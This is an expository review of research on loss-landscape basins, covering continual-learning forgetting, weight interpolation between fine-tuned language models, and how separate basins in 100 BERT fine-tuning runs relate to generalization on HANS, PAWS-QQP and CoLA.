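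However, the rehearsal solution lies in a poor part of this region. The networks fitted the stored examples almost perfectly, but their loss on the full task-1 test set was much higher. The two losses were similar near the first solution and diverged toward the edge of the region, where rehearsal ends. In the worked example, suppose the curvature in the x direction is estimated as 1 from the stored examples, when it is actually 10. Descent on this flawed joint loss ends at about (0.18, 1.80), where the estimated task-1 loss is 0.18 but the true loss is 0.32.

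Verwimp and colleagues added a few training steps on the stored examples alone after each task, to pull the network back from the edge. With 100 stored examples in total, average accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.3% on MNIST and from 25.7% to 29.8% on Mini-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 46.7% to 47.4%, which is within the variation between runs. They took the gains as support for their account of the edge. A simpler explanation is that the extra steps may have corrected a bias toward the newest task, which had supplied half of every batch.

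### What broad pretraining adds

All these networks started from random weights, so the first task was their only pretraining. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (Mehta, Patil and colleagues, 2021) compared randomly initialized networks with pretrained ones, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for text and ResNet-18 for images. To keep the image comparison fair, they pretrained on ImageNet without the 267 classes that resembled anything in CIFAR-100.

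The table shows the results of plain sequential training. Forgetting is the average fall in a task's accuracy, in percentage points, from its best level to its level at the end of the sequence. Sharpness is the largest relative rise in loss, in percent, within a small neighborhood of each solution. The neighborhoods for text and images differ in size.

| Task sequence | Forgetting, random start | Forgetting, pretrained | Sharpness, random start | Sharpness, pretrained |
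|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo question topics, in five parts | 26.4 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Five text datasets | 36.7 | 16.7 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100, in five parts | 23.7 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, in 20 parts | 39.1 | 13.8 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Five image datasets | 51.5 | 38.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Pretrained networks forgot less in every sequence. On text, learning the tasks better initially does not fully explain this, because pretraining raised accuracy just after learning each task only slightly, from 94.2% to 95.2% on the Yahoo topics.

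Mehta and colleagues also interpolated from the solutions of the first two tasks to those of later tasks. The loss on the earlier task rose much more gradually in pretrained networks than in those without pretraining, even though their weights had moved about as far in the plotted cases. They explain this by arguing that pretraining leads to wider, flatter minima, where later changes to the weights raise the loss less.

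The interpolation results support this, but the sharpness measurements fit it poorly. On the five text datasets, pretraining cut forgetting by more than half but sharpness by only 13%. On the five image datasets, it cut forgetting by only a quarter but sharpness by 95%. Training the pretrained network on the image datasets with sharpness-aware minimization, which favors flat regions, reduced forgetting from 38.3 to 25.6 points, yet the measured sharpness stayed at 0.1. One likely reason is that the measure uses 100 random directions, which later training does not follow.

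Pretraining also makes MC-SGD much less necessary when the tasks are similar. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 parts, MC-SGD improved average accuracy by 23 percentage points when training started from random weights (38.9% to 62.2%), but by less than 3 when it started from pretrained weights (82.0% to 84.7%). On the five image datasets, which range from house numbers to clothing, it still added 25 points to the pretrained network. Apparently, a pretrained network stays in a low-loss region shared by similar tasks even without MC-SGD, but training on very different tasks still moves it out of that region.

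Larger and more broadly pretrained language models forgot less on the five text datasets. Forgetting was 16.7 points for DistilBERT, 13.6 for BERT-base, 10.2 for BERT-large and 9.5 for RoBERTa-base, which had more varied pretraining data than BERT. Mehta and colleagues say the same holds for a sequence of 15 text tasks, but with plain training they measured more forgetting for BERT-large (23.4 points) than for DistilBERT (18.8). BERT-large still finished with higher accuracy because it had learned each task better to begin with.

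### Language models fine-tuned in sequence

Later studies of language models mostly interpolate between a model's weights before and after it learns a new task. In *Analyzing and Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting in Parameter Efficient Tuning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model with LoRA on a series of tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and law. After each task, they mixed the new LoRA weights with the previous ones. Some mixtures had higher average accuracy across the old and new tasks than either set of weights alone.

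Averaging performance over tasks favors mixtures of specialists, as in the tests by Gueta and colleagues. In the worked example, the best mixture on the line from the task-1 solution to the sequential solution is about 80% of the way along. Its total loss is 4.03, compared with 5.05 at the sequential solution. The multitask solution, which is not on that line, has a total loss of only 0.20. Some mixtures also matched or beat both endpoints on the newest task alone. This is harder to explain as a compromise between tasks, and it suggests that fine-tuning had gone too far even for the newest task.

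Ren and colleagues built a training method on this that keeps two sets of LoRA weights. One learns the new task, and the other is a slow-moving average of the first. The method improved on earlier ones by up to 11%, but it also replays stored examples and penalizes changes in how the model represents them, so the gain does not measure the effect of interpolation alone. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a method for malware classifiers, likewise merges each new solution with the previous one. The paper claims low-loss lines only between consecutive solutions, and only when the curvature is bounded and the tasks do not differ much.

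*Task Vector Descent*, from October 2026, studies how much of each update a model should keep. The model trains on L batches in a row from one source, such as legal texts or computer code. If this changes its weights by Δ, the method keeps only a fraction λ of the change and continues from there:

new weights = old weights + λΔ

This is a step along the line between the model before and after the batches. One might expect a lower learning rate to do the same job, but the two differ in the second-order terms. Let η be the learning rate, G the sum of the batches' gradients at the old weights, and C the correction that arises because each batch shifts the point at which the next gradient applies. For plain gradient descent, approximately,

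keeping a fraction λ: −ληG + λη²C

learning rate λη: −ληG + λ²η²C

Keeping a fraction of the change preserves more of what the model learned from the batches as a sequence.

The differences were largest when training stayed on one source for many batches. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights was pretrained further on ten kinds of text, with 512 consecutive batches of each. Keeping 60% of each change in the weights lowered the loss by an average of 0.463 bits per token from its starting level, compared with 0.386 for keeping the full change and 0.412 for lowering the learning rate to 60% of its original value. When the source switched after every batch, keeping the full change worked best.

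The same held for later stages of training. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights learned four kinds of puzzle by imitating worked solutions, in runs of 32 examples. Its score, the share of puzzles for which at least one of four attempts was correct, rose by 41.5 percentage points when it kept 40% of each update and by 30.4 when it kept each update in full. Partial updates also gave better average scores with GRPO, but scaling back an individual GRPO update recovered little performance on the other puzzles, possibly because GRPO had reduced it less to begin with. That would fit the very short GRPO updates in the comparison with evolution strategies.

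*Task Vector Descent* found the same benefit from partial updates when it trained a GPT-2-sized model from random weights, so this benefit is not in itself evidence of a basin inherited from pretraining. These experiments also did not evaluate models along the line between a sequentially trained language model and a jointly trained one, the comparison Mirzadeh and colleagues made for image networks.

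Some tests show how far a language model can move during fine-tuning before mixing its weights with the original ones stops working. In one, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on mathematics problems for 20,000 steps, and the original weights were mixed with those of 15 checkpoints saved along the way. Accuracy on GSM8K changed smoothly along the line from the original model to each checkpoint. Because GSM8K measures the skill the model was training on, the test provides little evidence about forgetting.

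The other test used Qwen2.5 and its descendant Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on about 5.5 trillion further tokens. The 7-billion-weight versions solved 63.4% and 68.8% of a set of short programming problems, respectively. A mixture with 40% of the Coder model solved 18.2%, compared with 65.6% for the same weighted average of the two scores. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks also fell, from 68.8% and 65.1% for the two models to 43.8% when they were mixed. The versions with 1.5 and 3 billion weights showed similar drops. Because these are released models rather than a controlled experiment, the amount of extra training may not be the only cause. Still, the two models were not linearly connected, even though one descends directly from the other.

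## Do separate basins correspond to different ways of generalizing?

In BERT text classifiers, separate basins correspond at least partly to different ways of generalizing. Models separated by a loss barrier tend to make different mistakes on diagnostic sets, even when they score almost the same on ordinary test data. The difference is large for natural language inference and small for spotting duplicate questions. For judging grammar, the difference depends on a single model.

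### One hundred runs of the same model

The question grew out of work on random seeds. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the seed. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's validation data. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

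On the HANS diagnostic set, the same models ranged from 5% to 55% accuracy on one of the main categories. Part of that category consists of sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

A single run can therefore be misleading. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS and tested one fine-tuned BERT, which scored 0% on the swapped pairs. From that run alone, one might have concluded that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI always ignores who did what to whom.

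### What HANS tests

HANS targets three heuristics for deciding whether one sentence implies another. For each, the table gives a sentence pair that the heuristic wrongly labels as an implication, and the accuracy of the 100 models on pairs of that kind.

| Heuristic | Rule | Pair on which it fails | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence implies any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 5–55% | 28% |
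| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1–14% | 5% |
| Constituent | A sentence implies any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 3–24% | 13% |

The rules are nested, since a complete clause is also an unbroken run of words, and a run of words is also a set of words from the sentence. McCoy and colleagues kept the categories separate by excluding a pair from a category if a narrower rule also covers it.

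The dataset contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and the heuristic gives the right answer on half of them. A model that strictly followed the heuristic would score 100% on that half and 0% on the other, while random guessing would score 50% on both. The table reports accuracy on the half where the heuristic fails, so a score below 50% means that the model gives the heuristic's wrong answer more often than random guessing would.

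All 100 models scored at least 93% on the lexical-overlap pairs where the correct answer is yes, so the ones that did well on the pairs where it is no were not answering no to everything. They were telling the two kinds of pair apart to some extent.

Few examples in MNLI discourage a model from using these heuristics. Of its roughly 393,000 training pairs, 2,158 support the lexical-overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. In about half of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model could classify them correctly with another shortcut. People don't seem to share the bias, since crowd workers scored about the same whether the correct answer was no (77%) or yes (75%).

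Within the lexical-overlap category, the models' success depended heavily on the construction:

| What the model must notice | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object have swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| A prepositional phrase separates subject and verb | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| A relative clause changes who did what | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" did not act on each other | 12% | 72% | 45% |
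| The first sentence is passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Even the best models failed on passives such as "The student was stopped by the doctor", so whatever they had learned about word order did not extend to this construction.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss surface has many local minima that are equally attractive to training, so the seed more or less arbitrarily determines where a run ends. They did not examine the surface, but Juneja and colleagues did, using the same 100 models.

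### From convexity gaps to clusters

The first comparison used the five best and five worst models on the lexical-overlap pairs. Interpolating between two of the best models, or between two of the worst, produced no barrier in MNLI loss, but the loss generally rose between one of the best and one of the worst. Since the worst models were well connected to one another, they were not just failed runs scattered around the loss surface.

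That comparison used HANS scores to pick the models. To find groups without using HANS, Juneja and colleagues then did the following:

1. Interpolate between every pair of models, 4,950 pairs in all, and measure the loss on MNLI validation examples.
2. Compute the convexity gap of each line, which is the largest barrier on any part of it, and treat it as the distance between the two models.
3. Apply spectral clustering. This method treats the models as a network with stronger links where the distance is smaller, places strongly linked models near each other in a new space, and divides them into groups there.
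4. Compare how the groups perform on HANS.

HANS enters only at the last step, so the method does not guarantee that the groups will differ on it.

The table of distances is better evidence for separate basins than the clustering, because clustering into two groups always produces two, whether or not there are two basins. In the table, blocks of models have small gaps among themselves and larger gaps to the rest. The boundary between the clusters is not sharp, and models in the larger cluster that lay near it behaved a little more like those in the smaller one.

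The researchers also gave each model a continuous score, its distance from the center of one cluster minus its distance from the center of the other. This score predicted lexical-overlap accuracy fairly well. Halving the sample to 256 examples weakened the correlation, but its absolute value was still 0.65, and the clusters did not change. Using the ordinary loss barrier instead of the convexity gap lowered it to 0.49, so bumps that the ordinary barrier misses seem to carry useful information.

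They repeated the procedure for two other tasks. QQP is the task of deciding whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, and CoLA is the task of deciding whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The table shows the mean scores of the clusters for all three tasks.

| Test data | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Standard deviation in larger cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
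| MNLI | Accuracy | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.002 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | Accuracy | 0.301 | 0.096 | 0.110 |
| QQP | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.001 |
| PAWS-QQP, a diagnostic set | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 | 0.005 |
| CoLA, in-distribution | Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.017 |
| CoLA, out-of-distribution | Matthews correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 | 0.015 |

F1 combines the share of a model's "duplicate" answers that are correct with the share of actual duplicates that the model finds. The Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for answers unrelated to the correct labels. Both are useful when one label is more common than the other.

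### The two MNLI clusters

The smaller MNLI cluster had 12 models and the larger one had 88. The clusters differed by only half a percentage point on MNLI but by more than 20 points on the lexical-overlap pairs. All 12 models in the smaller cluster scored below about 16% on those pairs. Juneja and colleagues describe them as behaving like bag-of-words models, whose output depends on which words occur but not on their order.

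The larger cluster did better than the smaller one, but its models still averaged only 30% accuracy on these pairs, which is worse than guessing. The paper's term for them, "generalizing models", describes only how they rank among the 100 runs.

The clusters also leave much of the original puzzle unexplained. From the cluster sizes, means and standard deviations, one can calculate how much of the variance in lexical-overlap accuracy lies between the clusters:

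- between clusters: 0.88 × 0.12 × (0.301 − 0.096)² ≈ 0.0044
- within clusters: 0.88 × 0.110² + 0.12 × 0.033² ≈ 0.0108

Cluster membership therefore accounts for about 29% of the variance in HANS scores. The rest is within clusters, nearly all of it in the larger one, which contains every model that scored between 16% and 55%. The continuous score, with a correlation of 0.65, accounts for about 42%. But two runs can share a basin and still differ a great deal on HANS.

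A low score does not reliably identify a model's basin either. If accuracy in the larger cluster is roughly normally distributed, eight or nine of its 88 models also scored below 16%.

The order is reversed on the constituent pairs. The models that did best there tended to be in the bag-of-words cluster, while those in the larger cluster were more likely to accept "The artist slept" as following from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Juneja and colleagues infer that models in the larger cluster use a heuristic of their own, constituent overlap. A model must recognize which words form a grammatical unit to use this heuristic, so they call the larger cluster syntax-aware and the smaller one syntax-unaware.

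Models blind to syntax do better on the constituent pairs, so the result is more than a split between good and bad models. This is surprising, because a strict bag-of-words rule would fail on all of those pairs. One possible explanation is that some answers can be guessed from individual words. Among the constituent pairs on which the heuristic fails, the 100 models did best when a clause followed a word such as "unless" or "if" (41% on average), and next best when it followed a verb such as "said" (17%). A model could learn to predict entailment less often when those words appear, without parsing the sentence.

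The effect on constituent pairs is also limited, because no model scored above 24% on them overall. The reversal only changes which models made slightly fewer errors.

The results on the subsequence pairs support the paper's conclusion that sensitivity to syntax describes the difference between the clusters better than sensitivity to word position. Models that did badly on these pairs tended to be in the bag-of-words cluster, and the clusters were less distinct than on the other two categories. If the larger cluster were simply more sensitive to position, it should have stood out in its use of the subsequence heuristic, which depends on words being next to each other.

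### Duplicate questions

For the paraphrase task, Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models on QQP and again found two clusters. The diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, comes from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019). Software swapped words of the same type within Quora questions, and a language model filtered out unnatural results. People then corrected the remaining questions and judged whether each pair still had the same meaning. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" contain the same words but are not duplicates. Such pairs are rare in ordinary QQP data, where only about 1,000 of the 400,000 pairs have identical words and 80% of those are duplicates.

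The cluster with the higher QQP score also scored higher on PAWS-QQP, but only by 0.012. That difference is 2.4 times the standard deviation between runs, so it is probably not due to chance. But the difference in behavior is tiny, and the clusters overlap. The best model in the smaller cluster scored about 0.433, close to the average of the larger cluster.

Neither cluster's models had really learned to handle reordered words. About 31% of all PAWS-QQP pairs are duplicates. If the test portion has the same share, a model that always answered "duplicate" would have an F1 of about 0.48, higher than the average of either cluster. The larger cluster's average would beat that trivial model only if fewer than 28% of the test pairs were duplicates. Zhang and colleagues found much the same in accuracy. Their BERT model scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on PAWS-QQP, about the score from calling every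 pair a duplicate.

F1 is also an awkward measure here because a model that answers "duplicate" less often, without getting better at telling the pairs apart, can score lower. A slightly higher F1 is therefore weak evidence that a model relies less on word overlap.

On QQP's own validation data, the clusters separate much more cleanly, with means seven standard deviations apart. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristic behind PAWS-QQP may not correctly describe what distinguishes these basins. The QQP result is better evidence that separate groups exist than it is for any particular account of how they generalize.

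### Grammatical acceptability

*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced CoLA, a set of 10,657 example sentences from books and papers on linguistics. For example, "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable, and "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not. The training sentences and the in-distribution test sentences come from the same 17 publications. The out-of-distribution sentences come from six others, some about constructions that the training sources may barely cover. To do well on these, a model has to apply what it has learned about English grammar more widely, rather than avoid one specific shortcut.

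Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 48 models and found very few barriers between them. One model accounted for all the substantial convexity gaps and formed a cluster by itself. Its Matthews correlation on in-distribution data was average, at 0.600, but its out-of-distribution score of 0.576 was the highest of the 48. The other models averaged 0.537 out of distribution. Five linguistics students averaged 0.697 on 200 CoLA sentences drawn from both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution publications.

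If isolation were unrelated to generalization, the isolated model would have had a 1 in 48 chance of also being the best. That is suggestive, but it is only one model, and the difference amounts to roughly nine more correct answers on a validation set of 516 sentences. The researchers also used a different training script for CoLA because it produced more pronounced barriers, and they think a second cluster appeared in this set of runs largely by chance.

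On MNLI, the models outside the main basin did worse on the lexical-overlap pairs, but on CoLA, the model outside the main basin generalized better. If basins do correspond to different ways of generalizing, the one that most runs reach is not necessarily the best.

### HANS loss between two models

Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on HANS lexical-overlap pairs along the line between two heuristic models' weights, and it fell considerably toward the middle. The heuristic basin therefore contains weights with a lower HANS loss than those reached by training. If a basin fixed how a model generalizes, mixing two heuristic models should give one that does as badly on HANS as they do. Between two generalizing models, HANS loss fell only slightly, although MNLI loss fell more than it did between heuristic models.

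However, lower loss did not consistently mean more correct answers. Some of the improvement between heuristic models could come from mixtures that make the same mistakes less confidently. The paper likewise suggests that the mixtures differ in calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

MNLI loss peaked between a heuristic model and a generalizing one, but HANS loss did not. MNLI accuracy also fell at the peak, so the mixtures there were worse at the task itself but not especially bad at resisting the heuristic.

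### Differences inside the models

The internal features of these models also differ, mostly in the last layers. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the lexical-overlap pairs and stitched them together by feeding the output of one model's early layers directly into another's later layers. They then measured accuracy on MNLI.

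Switching from one model to another at an early layer barely affected accuracy. Switching after more than three quarters of the layers reduced accuracy significantly when one model was heuristic and the other generalizing, but barely when both were the same kind. CKA, a measure of feature similarity, also separated the groups only in the later layers. Brown and colleagues conclude that the models build similar, generally useful features and diverge into heuristic and syntactic strategies late in the network.

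The experiment shows where the features become incompatible, but it may not show which layers determine a model's strategy, because the stitched models were tested on MNLI, where both strategies work. Testing them on HANS would have shown whether a stitched model adopts the strategy of the model that supplied its later layers. The groups also came from the extremes of the HANS ranking rather than from the clusters. Brown and colleagues treat these two divisions as essentially equivalent, but scores vary too widely within the larger cluster for the match to be that close.

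Kwok and colleagues found a related pattern in BERT models fine-tuned on QNLI and on MRPC, another paraphrase dataset. Pairs of models with higher loss barriers between them also had less similar internal features, as measured by a version of CKA. They take this as a sign of real functional differences, though CKA compares the models' features rather than their answers.

### Evidence from other models

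*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) deliberately created image classifiers with different strategies and tested whether they were connected. It added an artificial cue to varying shares of the training images, so that some models came to rely on the cue and others did not. Models that relied on different features were not linearly connected, even after reordering their neurons, but curved low-loss paths between them were easy to find. This agrees with the BERT results and extends them to images. Differences in strategy were easier to produce here, though, because the models trained on different data, whereas the BERT models diverged after training on the same data.

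Changing only the random seed can also split runs into groups in quite different settings. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained to add numbers with their digits in reverse order fell into successful and failing groups when tested on longer numbers. When this happens, the average accuracy over seeds can be one that hardly any run has. The split is in accuracy, so it does not show that the groups occupy separate basins.

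BERT still has the weakness that HANS exposed. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT models with standard fine-tuning scored 9.5% on average on the lexical-overlap pairs where the heuristic fails, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over three seeds. A method designed to remove shortcuts raised the average to 55.5%, but the results still depended heavily on the seed, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points.

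There is less evidence for larger language models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) used HANS to test Llama-2 models with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on MNLI. After further training on synthetic data in which word overlap always meant entailment, the models' accuracy dropped toward zero on the lexical-overlap pairs where that heuristic fails. A much larger model than BERT can therefore still learn the shortcut from data in which it always works. But the experiment varied the data rather than the seed and did not interpolate between models, so it does not test whether runs of a larger model that differ only in seed split into basins as BERT's did.

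## Could something other than the basin explain the difference in generalization?

The BERT classifiers in the two MNLI clusters differ in how they handle word order, but also in their accuracy on MNLI itself and in how far apart their weights are. Something other than the barrier between the clusters may therefore explain the difference in generalization. Most of the evidence comes from the appendices to Juneja and colleagues' paper. It counts fairly clearly against two alternatives, sharper minima and reordered neurons. Overall model quality and distance between weights are harder to dismiss, especially on the duplicate-question task.

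### Sharper minima

Loss might rise between heuristic and generalizing models simply because the heuristic ones sit in narrower minima, where a small move in any direction does damage. To test this, Juneja and colleagues measured the sharpness of each minimum:

sharpness = 100 × (highest loss nearby − loss of the model) / (1 + loss of the model)

"Nearby" means each weight w can change by at most about 0.00001 × (|w| + 1). The search for the highest loss ran gradient descent in reverse, pulling the weights back whenever they left this neighborhood.

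The table compares sharpness with other predictors of accuracy on the HANS lexical-overlap pairs. Each of the other predictors is based on a model's position relative to the two clusters, but they use different measures of the distance between models. The correlations are absolute values from the conference version of Juneja and colleagues' paper.

| Predictor | Correlation with HANS lexical-overlap accuracy |
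|---|---|
| Convexity gap, MNLI training loss | 0.695 |
| Convexity gap, MNLI validation loss | 0.674 |
| Area under the loss curve between models | 0.674 |
| Euclidean distance between weights | 0.600 |
| Loss barrier, MNLI validation loss | 0.499 |
| Sharpness | 0.242 |

Sharpness accounts for about 6% of the variance in HANS accuracy, while the convexity gap accounts for about 45%. The models were also about equally sharp, with values from roughly 2.4 to 3.1. If narrow minima caused the barriers, the loss should rise most on the line between two heuristic models, since both would sit in narrow minima, but those pairs were well connected.

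The neighborhood was tiny, so this does not rule out differences in shape farther from the models. But the convexity gap already measures something close to a difference that appears only farther away.

### Better models overall

A more serious possibility is that some runs simply produced models that are better at everything, including HANS. Scores on ordinary test data do separate the clusters. The table shows how far the smaller cluster's mean and its best model fall below the larger cluster's mean, in standard deviations of the larger cluster.

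| Test data | Smaller cluster's mean | Smaller cluster's best model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| QQP | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| PAWS-QQP | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| CoLA, in-distribution | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CoLA, out-of-distribution | −2.60 | −2.60 |

Juneja and colleagues reply that the MNLI clusters are more informative about HANS accuracy than about MNLI accuracy, because even the best model in the smaller cluster is 1.3 standard deviations down on HANS and only 1.0 on MNLI. That comparison depends on a single model for each test. The cluster means and the correlations suggest that the clusters are more informative about MNLI accuracy. The cluster score correlates at 0.737 with MNLI accuracy and 0.674 with HANS accuracy.

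Their appendix also contains the numbers for a better test. Across the 100 models, MNLI accuracy and HANS lexical-overlap accuracy have a correlation of 0.49. If quality were the only link between a model's cluster score and its HANS accuracy, those two should have a correlation of about 0.737 × 0.49, or 0.36. The actual figure is nearly twice that. The standard formula for the correlation that remains after holding MNLI accuracy fixed gives

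(0.674 − 0.737 × 0.49) / √((1 − 0.737²)(1 − 0.49²)) ≈ 0.53

With the cluster score held fixed instead, the correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy is about −0.01. So given a model's position relative to the clusters, its MNLI accuracy barely helps predict its HANS accuracy. This is decent evidence that quality isn't the whole explanation. It isn't conclusive, because the models' MNLI accuracies span only 1.2 percentage points. That makes accuracy a noisy measure of quality, so controlling for it removes too little of quality's effect.

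Results on the constituent pairs, such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept", are also evidence against a difference in overall quality. Accuracy on the pairs where the constituent heuristic fails has a correlation of −0.33 with MNLI accuracy, and models that were better at everything should not do worse there. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the clusters differ in awareness of syntax and not in overall quality. But the two may be hard to separate, because a run that picks up more syntax from MNLI would probably gain a little accuracy on MNLI as a result.

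The quality explanation is much more plausible for duplicate questions. The cluster score correlates at 0.859 with performance on QQP and only 0.642 with performance on the diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP. Juneja and colleagues do not report the correlation between QQP and PAWS-QQP scores, but a value of about 0.75 would be enough for quality to explain the cluster score's entire correlation with PAWS-QQP.

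The in-distribution figures deserve somewhat less weight because the researchers measured both convexity gaps and in-distribution performance on the same validation sets, which could inflate the agreement between them. They did this because the test sets are not public. HANS accuracy does not have this problem, and its correlation with the gaps was slightly higher when the gaps were computed from training loss. Comparing MNLI accuracy with the training-loss gaps would have removed the overlap.

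CoLA is the only task where model quality doesn't explain any of the difference in generalization. The isolated model was 0.06 standard deviations below the others' mean in-distribution and 2.6 above it out-of-distribution. (The appendix text gives the in-distribution figure as 0.6, but the means and standard deviation in the paper's table give 0.06.) This would be the best evidence from any of the three tasks if it came from more than one model.

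### Too little training

Heuristic models might also learn more slowly and reach the generalizing strategy if training continued. Juneja and colleagues tracked models through the later part of training on QQP and found that heuristic models near the boundary drifted toward the generalizing cluster, while those deep inside their own cluster moved further in. This suggests the more central models would not switch with more training, but the runs lasted only three epochs (passes through the data).

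Longer training seems to help on HANS. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), which tests whether adding a graph of each sentence's meaning helps inference models, used three epochs to match earlier work, but its appendix notes that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten epochs at the same learning rate significantly improved HANS performance in every setting. Without interpolating between the models, we can't tell whether low-scoring runs moved into another basin or improved within the same one. Either way, a run's HANS score after three epochs may change with further training.

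### Distance without barriers

Clustering the models by the Euclidean distance between their weights does not use the loss, but it predicts generalization about as well as clustering by the convexity gap. On MNLI, the correlation with HANS accuracy is 0.600 for distance and 0.674 for the gap, a difference too small to mean much with 100 models. On QQP, the correlation with PAWS-QQP performance is higher for distance (0.852) than for the gap (0.642). The exact values may be unreliable, because the cluster scores in both distance plots differ in scale from those in the other plots by dozens of orders of magnitude, which suggests a numerical problem.

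Juneja and colleagues consider an extreme alternative in which there are no separate basins. In this case, all the models lie around the rim of one round hill, every slice through the hill looks nearly the same, and the gap between two models depends only on how far apart they are. Their evidence against this is that a given increase in the gap goes with a larger increase in distance inside a cluster than between clusters. They concede that the division is not stark.

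The distance between the models' weights is an outcome of training, as is the difference in generalization, so distance can't be the original cause of that difference. But it casts doubt on whether the loss surface matters. If distances alone are enough to sort the weights into two groups, the barrier between the groups may be a by-product of how far apart they are.

### Reordered neurons

If a barrier came only from the order of the neurons, it would have nothing to do with strategy. Juneja and colleagues looked for a better ordering within each attention head, one of the parallel units a transformer uses to relate words to one another. They found none, but acknowledge that their search could have missed one. Such searches do fail on transformers. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) tried many orderings of the attention heads and still found no linear connectivity on large datasets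 between models whose weights had all been re-initialized.

Separate evidence, though, suggests that neurons still line up across models fine-tuned from one checkpoint. Brown and colleagues stitched these BERT models together without a trained layer to translate the signals between them. Switching from one model to another at an early layer barely hurt accuracy, even between a heuristic model and a generalizing one. Accuracy should have collapsed if the neurons carrying those signals had been in different positions in the two models.

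### Noise in the measurement

Each convexity gap is computed from the loss at 11 points, measured on 512 examples. There are 165 ways to choose the two ends of a sub-segment and a point between them, and the gap is the largest excess among these. The largest of many noisy values tends to be too high, so even a perfectly straight loss curve would show a small gap.

Sampling error makes small gaps hard to interpret, but it probably did not create the clusters. All the points on a line use the same 512 examples, so much of the error cancels. Random errors would also tend to weaken any link with HANS accuracy rather than produce one. The area under the loss curve, which uses all 11 points instead of the largest excess, gives the same correlation of 0.674, although its clusters are less distinct.

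Error intervals would have helped show which barriers are distinguishable from zero, which the maximum alone does not. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of merging fine-tuned versions of a small decision-making model, also used 11 points per line but reported intervals for the barriers between runs with different seeds. One pair had an accuracy barrier of 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.5. Another had a barrier of 0.1, with an interval from −0.6 to 0.8, which includes zero.

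### A flat path through worse models

Juneja and colleagues also connected a heuristic and a generalizing MNLI model by a path with one to four bends, which they trained for low MNLI loss. After about 720 training steps, the MNLI loss was nearly constant along the path, but the loss on the HANS lexical-overlap pairs rose to a peak partway. The path therefore passed through models that do worse on those pairs while doing about equally well on MNLI.

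The straight line showed the opposite pattern, with a peak in MNLI loss but not in HANS loss. Low loss on the training task therefore does not determine a model's strategy, since models with the same MNLI loss can differ widely on HANS even when a path without a barrier connects them. The researchers remark that ordinary fine-tuning finds models that generalize even though heuristic ones are plentiful in the same low-loss region. However, they plot only one pair of models and trained the path without regard to HANS, so the path shows that heuristic models exist in the region but not how common they are.

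The result also limits what "basin" can mean here. *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against the idea that each basin holds one algorithm. Its example is a small network learning modular addition. The network first memorizes its training examples and only much later answers new ones correctly, but the circuits for the general method begin forming almost from the start. One commenter replied that adding any piece of circuitry puts a network in a new basin, which makes the link between basins and algorithms true by definition. Another pointed out that the link found by Juneja and colleagues applies only to straight paths between models. If curved paths are allowed, the heuristic and generalizing BERT models share a basin, so the link disappears.

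### Prediction and cause

Basins could predict strategies without causing them. For BERT on MNLI, the data support the claim that basins predict strategies, even with MNLI accuracy held fixed. On QQP, the data support it only weakly, because model quality may explain the link.

It is also plausible that a common cause determines both which basin a run ends in and how well it generalizes. The runs differ only in their random seeds, so the difference between the clusters originates with the seed. Perhaps some runs start to use word order early, which moves their weights in a different direction and also improves their HANS scores. This would explain why distance, the convexity gap and MNLI accuracy all track HANS accuracy. But nobody has identified such an event in training or tested its effect by turning it on and off.

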